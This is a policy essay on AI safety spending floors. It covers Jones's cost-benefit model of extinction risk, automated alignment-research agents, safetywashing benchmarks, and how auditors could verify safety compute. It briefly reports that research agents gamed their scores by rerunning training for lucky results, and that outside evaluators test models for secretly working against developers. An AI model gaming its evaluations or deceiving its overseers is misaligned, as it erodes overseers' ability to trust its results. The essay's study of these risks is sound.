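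The outside assessors could eventually make spending claims easier to check, depending on what they are asked to examine. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. As ITPro describes them, none of these assignments covers how OpenAI divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let its outside evaluators monitor measurements such as those it published in September, which include the safety share of its research compute.

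## How large should the spending be?

Economists have a standard method for working out how much a society should pay to avoid a risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied it to the risk that AI causes human extinction. He concluded that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP) a year for a decade to reduce that risk. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

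The conclusion depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which Jones had to assume. His calculation also appears to leave out most of the cost. It gives a share of national income, so it cannot show what share of a research budget an AI developer should spend on safety.

### From COVID-19 to the value of a life

Jones starts with the pandemic, when Americans cut back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If 4% of GDP was a reasonable price for limiting a 0.3% risk, a similar sum for AI would seem reasonable too. Jones gives this comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

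His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies set at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure describes small risks spread over many people. If 100 people each pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, they pay $10 million in total and save one life on average. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the average GDP per person of about $85,000. If people spread the payment over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives, it comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

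People should pay at most that amount to remove the whole risk, and the right amount depends on how much of the risk their money can remove.

### The formula

Jones imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of years, humanity either dies out or survives, and a survivor enjoys the rest of their life. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar would bring as much benefit through consumption as through a better chance of survival. At that point:

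s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

- **s** is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so 1 − s is the share left for consumption.
- **η** (eta) is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- **δ** (delta) is the probability of extinction.
- **v** is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones's example uses values he considers low. He sets η at 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He sets δ at 1% over two decades. Dividing $10 million by average American consumption of $56,000 a year gives a v of about 180. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and s is also about 1.8%.

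In a draft from January 2025, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal". By March he had changed the wording to "could be optimal". In slides from July, he reached the same 1.8% by assuming ten times the effectiveness and one tenth of the risk. He had no measurements to favour one pair of numbers over the other. Combining the lower effectiveness with the lower risk would have given 0.18%.

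### Results of the full model

In the full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones assumes that extinction has a 1% probability if nobody spends anything, and that no amount of money can remove half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If n is the number of years' worth of GDP spent, the remaining risk is:

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)ⁿ

The first year's worth of GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the second lowers it only to 0.625%. With ten years to prepare, Jones calculates that the best course is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

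| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
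| Five years to prepare instead of ten | 16.9% |
| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Better safety research does not always justify a larger budget. When Jones raises the assumed effectiveness from 50% to 80%, optimal spending falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values for the main inputs. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from 0% to 100%. He repeated the simulations with some concern for future generations, and again with initial risks of up to 10%.

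| Simulations | Average optimum | Runs with an optimum of at least 1% of GDP | Runs with an optimum of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 8.1% of GDP | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| With concern for future generations | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| With risks of up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

The 65.1% is a share of runs, not the probability that such spending is worthwhile. Jones chose the ranges and treated every value within them as equally likely. Someone who thought spending was more likely to be very ineffective than very effective would get more zeros.

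### Effectiveness and cost

Jones gives a simple test for when the optimum is zero. People should spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below 1: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 at baseline), the number of years available (10), and the value of eliminating all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). At baseline the product is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the optimum would be zero. The optimum would also be zero if the removable share were a fifth as large, or if the initial risk were 0.1%.

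Effectiveness is the input with the least evidence behind it. The value of a life comes from long-standing government practice, and the risk estimates come from surveys of experts, although their guesses could be badly wrong. For effectiveness, Jones offers only what "seems plausible", and he ends his July slides by asking what evidence exists.

The baseline result also appears to miscount costs. Jones's equation includes the effect of ten years of spending but seems to subtract only one year of lost consumption. On his own figures, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk.

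Charging for all ten years would divide the 3 in Jones's test by ten and make the baseline optimum zero. The initial risk would have to be 10%, instead of 1%, for spending 15.8% of GDP to be optimal, and 5% for spending 8.3%. Those risks match the survey medians, so people who trust the surveys could still defend very large budgets, but the baseline would no longer support Jones's claim that a 1% risk is enough. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages would also fall. In the short example, the 1.8% would become a share of one year's income spread over two decades, or 0.09% a year. That is about $28 billion a year, far below $310 billion.

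### Objections to the value of life

In a published response to the paper, the economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly against AI risk but questions whether the $10 million figure applies to extinction (Chevalier 2025, *Existential AI risk*). Agencies use the figure for risks such as car crashes, where the people who pay are mostly the people who benefit. But a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

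She tests the figure on asteroids, which could also destroy a country or all of humanity. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence lowered the chance of an impact wiping out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That is about 4,000 expected lives saved in a population of 340 million, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's method would justify spending $7.5 million per life, because people would be ten years older when the AI risk arrives. Americans have therefore paid about a tenth of that amount, although a 2023 survey found that only 9% of adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA.

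The estimate is rough because Chevalier had to guess how far the programme reduced the danger. It is also evidence of what governments do pay, whereas Jones asks what they should pay. Chevalier allows that people may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths would imply, but they may also find tiny probabilities hard to judge. If the second explanation is right, the asteroid budget is too small and is no reason to reject Jones's figure. Chevalier's point about other countries is harder to answer, because Jones treats society as one person who both pays and benefits, so his model leaves out countries that let others pay.

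Another objection is that the money could do more good elsewhere. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) presented Jones's paper on an online forum in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. A commenter replied that charities can save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist answered that Jones was following the usual rules of American cost-benefit analysis, which count American lives at American values. That is a fair defence of the paper as advice to the US government, but it would not persuade a donor who can spend the money anywhere.

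Estimates of what survival is worth can also vary greatly with people's attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what chance of immediate extinction a society should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year. The answer is 45% if the benefit of extra income fades slowly as people get richer, but about 0.3% if it fades somewhat faster. Jones avoids much of this problem by fixing the value of a life at a figure that agencies already use, and by assuming that companies will develop AI in any case.

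He also assumes that more spending never increases the risk. That may be too optimistic in a field where the same project can advance both safety and capabilities.

### Why the model does not yield one-third

Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of AI research budgets. Jones calculated a share of national income, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 also happen to mention a third, but it is "1/3 of 1% of GDP", or about 0.33% of the American economy, which he equates with $100 billion.

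*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026, mostly in data centres and equipment.

| Quantity | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| One-third of the invented developer's R&D budget | $4bn |
| One-third of 1% of US GDP | $100bn |
| 1% of US GDP | $310bn |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740bn |
| 8.1% of US GDP (average of Jones's main simulations) | $2,500bn |
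| 15.8% of US GDP (his baseline) | $4,900bn |

One percent of GDP, or $310 billion, is more than two-fifths of what the four companies are investing. Reaching that sum would take 78 companies the size of the hypothetical developer, each spending a third of its R&D budget. Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP is more than three times the four companies' entire investment, so no share of developers' research budgets could supply it. The companies could not easily find even $310 billion by cutting back elsewhere. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $42.4 billion more over the past year than its operations brought in.

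Jones's "mitigation" also covers much more than research. The 4% of GDP lost during the pandemic was income that people gave up by staying at home. The equivalent for AI would be income lost by developing it more slowly, and his August slides list slowing down as a possible strategy. A country could therefore spend 1% of GDP on mitigation in this sense while spending little on safety research.

An economist deriving one company's share would need to know how much risk its safety research removes, how much the company loses by doing less of other work, and what its rivals do. Jones's model does not include companies. He raises the question of a GPU tax but otherwise leaves open how to make developers bear the risks they create.

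Current spending is far below any of these totals, though by less than some comparisons suggest. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. The estimate comes from databases of grants, so it largely misses work that developers fund themselves. If Anthropic's July share was typical, its safety compute alone cost more than three times that sum in the first half of 2026.

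### How quickly could researchers use the money?

A budget can grow much faster than the number of people able to spend it well. Suppose a safety researcher costs $1 million a year and uses another $3 million of compute. The invented developer's $4 billion would then support 1,000 researchers, and $310 billion would support 77,500. If a law required such sums at once, companies would compete for the same few specialists and salaries would rise, so total safety spending could double while the amount of research barely increased.

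In Jones's model, a field can use money equally well however fast it is spent. When he shortens the time available from ten years to five, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 16.9% of GDP a year. In practice, a shorter deadline leaves less time to train people, so the last dollars would probably achieve less.

AI systems that do research could loosen this limit. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that alignment research is limited by a shortage of human researchers, with many more promising ideas than people to pursue them. The team had nine AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers.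 The agents closed 97% within five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a broader test by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

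Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour.

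Wen and colleagues paid $22 per agent-hour, including compute for experiments. At that rate, $4 billion would run more than 20,000 agents around the clock for a year, so a company could use a large safety budget without hiring thousands of people. It is much less certain that the risk would fall in proportion, because agents need a score to work toward, and people still have to design tests that measure the right thing. Wen and colleagues expect designing those tests to become the bottleneck. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on a full-size Anthropic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

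A later attempt on a large model went better. Chen and colleagues had agents work for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the resulting model scored close to the released one on an automated audit of its behavior. But the agents had used that audit to choose their methods, so the score may overstate the improvement.

Some of the most serious dangers have no good test. A failure may be too new or rare for anyone to have built one, or it may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. The agents also need supervision, since the team caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods tried, mostly agents rerunning the same training in the hope of a lucky score.

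These limits affect how fast a legal minimum should rise. The 25% compute floor would require the hypothetical developer to increase its safety compute about sevenfold. If it had to do so within a year, it would probably put most of the new compute into problems that agents can already score. A gradual increase would give it time to train people and build tests for problems that agents can't yet score.

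## How could a regulator check that money or compute went to safety?

A regulator can use invoices, payrolls and data-centre records to verify most of a developer's research spending and compute use. These records rarely show the purpose of each project, which determines how much went to safety. A law can define safety work and have auditors apply the definition. Alternatively, it can avoid judging purpose by imposing a duty to publish, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

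### Work with two purposes

Much of a developer's safety work also improves its product. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The same training run can teach a model to write better summaries and to refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Interpretability may reveal that a model hides its intentions, and may also help engineers find out why it gets sums wrong. Security that stops thieves from stealing a dangerous model also protects a valuable trade secret. Monitoring can catch an agent breaking into another company's network or one about to delete a customer's files.

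Whether the invented developer meets its $4 billion spending floor, a third of its $12 billion R&D budget, depends on the definition (the amounts in the table are also invented):

| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of R&D | Compared with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities | $0.6bn | 5% | $3.4bn short |
| All of that, plus security and monitoring | $1.8bn | 15% | $2.2bn short |
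| All of that, plus training that makes models follow instructions | $4.2bn | 35% | $0.2bn above |

The developer does the same work in every row. Under the strict definition it would have to increase its safety spending almost sevenfold, while under the widest one it could cut $0.2 billion and still comply. A legislature cannot set a percentage and leave the definition to a later rule, because the definition determines whether the developer has to spend more.

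The regulator could compromise by counting part of the spending on mixed projects. If it counted half of the spending on security, monitoring and instruction-following, the developer would reach $2.4 billion, or 20%. But the choice of half is arbitrary, and the true proportion surely differs between projects.

Broad definitions of safety work are easy to find. The advocacy group ARI calls the one in its tax credit proposal "expansive", and it lists eight qualifying areas, including data privacy and governance as well as alignment. A company might do much of that work anyway to satisfy privacy law or its customers.

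Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest a much narrower test. They consider laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute, and want to avoid penalising developers for safety work that pushes a model over the threshold. They would let a developer exclude work from the total if its only purpose is to reduce risks to society and it does not make the model more capable. Their examples are removing child abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. The developer would have to justify each exemption in writing, in enough detail for an auditor to check.

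A spending floor would give developers the same incentive as such a threshold, since under both they gain by describing work as safety. The narrow test limits that, but it would exclude most training from human feedback and perhaps some interpretability too. If the test also excludes security, a company short of its target has a reason to move money from security to work that counts.

Anthropic used a more lenient rule for its July 2026 figure of 6%. It counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally, so a project that mainly serves safety can still count as safety work if it also helps the product a little. The rule still requires someone to decide which aim a project mainly serves, and Anthropic currently makes that decision itself.

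### Can test scores decide what counts?

A regulator could try to judge research by its results and count only spending that raises a model's scores on safety tests. But many of those scores go up whenever a model gets more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores track capability. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

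They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the one weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. With those weights written as PC₁, the capability score of model i is:

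(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% means that they have no consistent relationship, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. They repeated this with the compute used to train each model, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26.

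The table gives some of their results. A higher score on each benchmark means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
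| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised by trick prompts | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The first four benchmarks in the table exceed that level, so they are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A developer could train a larger model, see its ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores rise, and report the whole cost as safety spending.

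A score's formula can matter as much as what the test covers. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with the accuracy of the chat models, because its formula also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates errors in confidence had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. A company that chose the Brier score could therefore present almost any more accurate model as better calibrated.

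These correlations compare different models, so they are less useful for judging a particular research project, where an auditor wants to know what one method did to one model. A method might make a model more truthful without making it cleverer, even though clever models tend to be more truthful. An auditor could check this by testing the same model before and after the method is applied. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would help, but they found that researchers often dropped such rules once a benchmark became popular.

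A low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures anything important, either. The study also left out research on interpretability and on hidden backdoors in models, because those fields had no well-established benchmarks. Interpretability is central to even the strictest definition of safety work, so a regulator could not yet use scores to decide whether a large part of safety work should count. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change as training methods do, so the researchers recommend checking them regularly.

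Later studies have had more mixed results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records had a 71% correlation with a standard knowledge test, but accuracy on safe records alone had a 16% correlation. That second figure was 85% for the first nine models tested and fell as more were added, so a regulator relying on a small group of models could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The benchmark's headline score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 models with valid results.

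Some newer tests separate safety from capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply human rights to people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average harm score, where higher is safer, was 0.09 points lower. Spending that raised the harm score would be more convincing as safety work, because greater capability alone did not raise it.

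Even a good benchmark involves a judgment about which harms matter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which could be rated less safe than the much older GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. A company could spend $4 billion on good safety research and still finish the year with a lower score because its new model can do more. If the law had regulators look only at scores, that money would appear wasted.

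### Publication instead of a definition

Companies know far more about their own projects than any regulator does, so the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal is meant to spare regulators from having to distinguish safety research from capability research. The government would require each frontier developer to devote at least 70% of its compute to external inference (inference for customers outside the company) and at least 25% to "transparent" safety research. The remaining 5% could go to capability research.

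A developer could evade the customer minimum through an outside firm that poses as a customer, has a model generate and grade thousands of answers, and sends them back as training data. Under the AI Futures Project's rules, developers would therefore agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers. Auditors with roughly the access of a trusted employee would check that compute reported as external inference really served outsiders.

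To count a computing job towards the safety minimum, a company would by default have to publish the job's results and code. Some code could stay secret under exceptions agreed in advance, for example if it would reveal the design of a production model. Researchers who wanted to withhold more could appeal to the auditors, who would see the full records. The auditors would be told to make sure that any capability advance was made public.

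The government would start with a low minimum, such as 5%, and adjust the rules until the work seemed to help safety without helping capabilities too much. It would then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%. The AI Futures Project wants the first step to be small enough that it would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The invented developer spends $15 billion a year on compute, so the first step would require it to publish $0.75 billion worth of work. It already uses $0.54 billion of compute for safety, but any of that work it kept secret would not count.

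Publication should discourage cheating somewhat, because a company that ran a capability project on this compute would share the benefit with every competitor. But the floor forces the company to use the compute for published work anyway, so it may still gain more from capability work than from safety work. Suppose a capability experiment would be worth $150 million to the company in secret but only $30 million once its rivals can copy it, while a safety experiment of the same size might bring it nothing. If both count towards the floor, the company still does $30 million better with the capability experiment. It might decide against that experiment because its rivals would get the same improvement without paying for it. A company that is ahead would probably mind this more than one trying to catch up.

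Publication also makes abuse easier to notice. Outside researchers could point out that a supposed safety project was a method for training a model to program better, and the government could then tighten the rules. Publication is less effective against waste. A developer could meet the required minimum by rerunning a familiar experiment on a bigger model, using millions of dollars of compute and publishing all the code, yet learn almost nothing.

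A company could instead meet the floor by donating compute to safety nonprofits, which would let it avoid publishing. This would make a capability project harder to hide if the nonprofit is independent. The regulator would still need to decide which nonprofits qualify and check whether any had agreed to do what the donor wanted.

### The cost of working in the open

The AI Futures Project raises a serious objection to its own rule. A company that must publish its safety experiments will not want to run them with the code and methods behind its best models, because publication would leak them. Researchers would then work on older or simplified systems, and their findings might not apply to the models that pose the danger. Wen and colleagues failed to carry a method over from small models to a full-size one, which is some evidence of this problem.

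Allowing more redactions would make the research more relevant, but it would also weaken the deterrent. Suppose a company publishes a method that speeds up training only on its own secret model design. This meets the publication requirement, but competitors can't use the method, so the company keeps nearly all of the benefit. Auditors could refuse the redaction, but then the company would probably stop using that design in safety research. The AI Futures Project is unsure how much redaction to allow, which is one reason it wants a trial at 5–20% before anyone relies on the rule.

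Genuine safety research can also advance capabilities, and publishing it would spread those advances to everyone, including Chinese developers. When the AI Futures Project estimated how much the two floors would slow AI progress, it assumed that the 25% for safety would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. For the invented developer, this means that $3.75 billion of safety research would advance capabilities as much as $0.75 billion of capability research, doubling its effective capability effort from $0.75 billion to $1.5 billion.

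To avoid these leaks, the AI Futures Project offers a second design that it considers competitive with the first. Companies would keep their safety research private. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety and estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability insights from that research in its best models. The government would adjust the floor based on the estimated gains.

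Researchers could then work with production models, which is an advantage. However, the auditors would have to separate safety work from capabilities work, which the first design tries to avoid, and forecast the value of ideas nobody had used yet. It is also unclear whether the floor should go up or down. If a fifth of the invented developer's safety compute served capabilities, keeping $3.75 billion for safety alone would require raising the floor to about 31%. But a government mainly worried about the pace of AI might prefer a lower floor, since more of this mixed research would also speed up capabilities.

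The publication rule seems better to try first, because a mistake at 5% would do little harm and outsiders could see how companies responded. The private design is better suited to research that needs a company's most advanced models, and a law could allow it for a limited part of the total.

More broadly, its authors doubt the value of requiring any fixed share of compute. They would rather limit the risk each company creates, although they admit that assessors could misjudge that risk and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares apply to every developer alike, and officials would find it harder to justify ignoring a violation.

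### What chip monitoring can show

A data centre's operator knows how many chips it has and can record when they are busy. Sastry and colleagues discuss options including a register of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud providers and developers, and ways to monitor computing jobs while protecting privacy. A regulator could use these to work out the total compute figure for a compute floor without relying solely on the developer.

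Monitoring can also help distinguish training from inference. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can see which of the two a customer is running. According to IFP's guest post on Noahpinion, power meters at a data centre might also reveal the difference. A long training run typically keeps thousands of chips working in step, whereas inference rises and falls with customer demand during the day, so their patterns of electricity use can differ.

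But developers also run inference for themselves, to generate training data, test models, and let AI agents carry out research. In chip records, an agent designing a new model may look much like one writing software for a bank. To verify a 70% minimum for external inference, auditors would have to compare those records with customer accounts and bills. Free users complicate this because they use compute without paying, and a company could inflate their number by creating accounts itself.

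The purpose of research is even harder to see. Chen and colleagues' agents trained deception out of small models, and a company improving its customer-service bot could run similar training with different examples. The chips perform the same kinds of calculation in both cases, so an auditor can't distinguish them by measuring power use. The auditor has to look at the data, the code and the results, and would ideally find out whether the company later used the method in a product.

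Auditors couldn't read the records of every experiment, so they would have to check a sample. Suppose the invented developer labels $3.75 billion of compute as safety, and auditors examine 400 randomly chosen hours of chip time from it. If 40 of those hours are wrongly labelled, then roughly 10% of the compute, or about $0.38 billion, is mislabelled, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, or $0.11 billion. A modest sample can therefore expose large-scale cheating, but it can't settle disagreements about what safety means, which might lead two honest auditors to classify the same mixed project differently.

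More advanced tools could eventually let outsiders verify a computing job without seeing its contents. AI chips already have some ways to securely report which code they run. Other ideas are to repeat small parts of a calculation to check a company's account of it, or to have an AI system that both sides trust inspect the secret material. IFP warns that none of this technology is mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on it.

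Checking how money or compute was used is a bigger obstacle for a treaty between the United States and China than for a national law, because a government can send people into a company at home, question its staff and punish lies. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules. It suggests that if penalties are harsh enough, even interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them by law might suffice.

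Sastry and colleagues warn that close monitoring could expose personal information and commercial secrets, and give companies a reason to move their work where regulators can't see it. A regulator can reduce these risks by routinely collecting totals and examining only a sample of individual jobs.

### Auditing money and auditing compute

A regulator could use ordinary financial audits to check spending, since companies already keep invoices, contracts and payrolls, and accountants know how to test them. Spending figures also include staff, whereas a developer could meet a compute floor while employing too few researchers to use the chips well. But the amount reported as safety spending depends on how a company divides shared costs, such as those of a data centre that serves both researchers and customers.

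A company can also weaken either kind of floor by understating its total. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach V3. They also criticise guidelines from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that would let developers leave out discarded versions of a model. On Epoch AI's figures for 2024, counting only the final training of released models would have cut OpenAI's research compute total, and any floor based on it, by a factor of ten.

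One proposed standard counts everything that goes into developing a model, including failed attempts and the training of other models that help build it. It would need to be broader for a spending floor, because it excludes staff, general operations and hardware purchases. For a floor on a company's whole research budget, it would also have to cover basic research that isn't tied to any particular model.

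A developer could evade a floor more deliberately by moving work to a company it controls. If the invented developer transferred half of its $12 billion research budget to a sister company outside the law, its one-third floor would drop from $4 billion to $2 billion. Casper and colleagues would treat separate companies that formally collaborate on a model as a single developer. A floor would need at least that rule, which should also extend to companies under the same owner.

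A developer might also pay an outside firm to prepare training data or run experiments, and the firm's chips would not appear in the developer's own records. Casper and colleagues would count such purchases and accept a documented estimate of the compute based on market prices. The developer may not know how much compute the contractor used, but it knows what it paid, and an auditor can check the bill.

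They make an exception for models and data that anyone can download for free, since nobody could trace what all of these cost to make. Developers could abuse this as well, by releasing a half-finished model to the public, downloading it again and claiming that the earlier work no longer counted. Regulators could prevent this by counting anything the same developer had released recently, for example in the six months before a project began.

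Transfer prices, the prices that one part of a business charges another, could raise reported safety spending towards a required floor without any change in research. Suppose a sister company owns the invented developer's chips and doubles the hourly price it charges the safety team. The same safety compute would appear in the accounts as $1.08 billion instead of $0.54 billion. The sister company could keep its total charges the same by charging the capability teams slightly less. The group would spend nothing extra, and its safety researchers would get no more chips.

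A record of chip hours would expose this trick, but a company could still meet the required number of hours by giving the safety team its oldest chips, which can do much less in each hour. Counting the calculations that the chips perform would help, as would comparing the price per hour with what outside cloud companies charge for the same chip.

| Method of evasion | Effect on a money count | Effect on a compute count | Possible check |
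|---|---|---|---|
| Moving capability research to a sister company | The total shrinks | The total shrinks | Count companies with the same owner together |
| Hiring a contractor for capability work | The bill is visible | The contractor's chips may be missing | Estimate the compute from the bill |
| Overcharging the safety team for chips | Safety spending looks larger | None | Compare with chip hours and market prices |
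| Giving the safety team old chips | Depends on the internal price | Hours stay the same but less work gets done | Count calculations instead of hours |

For laws with cost and compute thresholds, Casper and colleagues recommend using both measures, partly because each can reveal errors or fraud in the other. The same reasoning applies to floors. A regulator might set the floor in compute and require matching accounts in money, or the reverse. The developer would have to submit an itemised report explaining each estimate and exemption, so that an auditor could challenge a particular entry rather than the total. Even if the accounts were accurate, these checks would not show a project's purpose.

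### Auditors need a right of entry

Some outside evaluators have found it frustrating to examine developers. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a writer at the research organisation METR described how it gathered information from several companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show in advance why each question mattered to that risk, and it could not make requests as open-ended as asking a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. A friend of the writer compared the process to checking a building's security by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" instead of looking at the plans.

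An audit of safety spending that depended on questionnaires could miss what the money or compute was used for. A company could accurately report the compute its safety team used without mentioning that the team had spent half the year improving a product. An auditor who could read the research plans and talk to the staff would be much more likely to find out.

The METR author would prefer all AI research to be open to outsiders, who could then find problems they had not thought to ask about. But the author admits that this would destroy enormously valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project's domestic rule requires openness only for research that counts towards the safety floor.

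Auditors also need to keep their access when a company dislikes their findings. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it as soon as an audit threatened to restrict its training. Another compared this with banking, where the law gives examiners access that a bank can't really refuse. A regulator enforcing a safety floor would need similar power over the computing records of the developer, its affiliates and its contractors. Without it, a company that had missed its target could stop showing auditors the records that would reveal the shortfall.

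## What happened when other laws fixed a spending share?

Governments have set minimum spending shares in other industries. Such rules in India, China and the United States all led companies to spend more on the chosen purpose. But Chinese companies also relabelled ordinary costs as research, some of India's most generous companies cut back towards the legal minimum, and American health insurers lost much of their reason to keep costs down.

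### The rules

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires some companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which includes causes such as education, health and the environment. A company that spends less must explain why. The rule has applied since the financial year ending in March 2015, and it covers any company with an annual profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), as well as companies with high sales or net worth. According to *Beyond disclosure*, the rule was expected to affect over 3,000 companies and generate about $2 billion of spending, and companies had broad discretion over where the money went.

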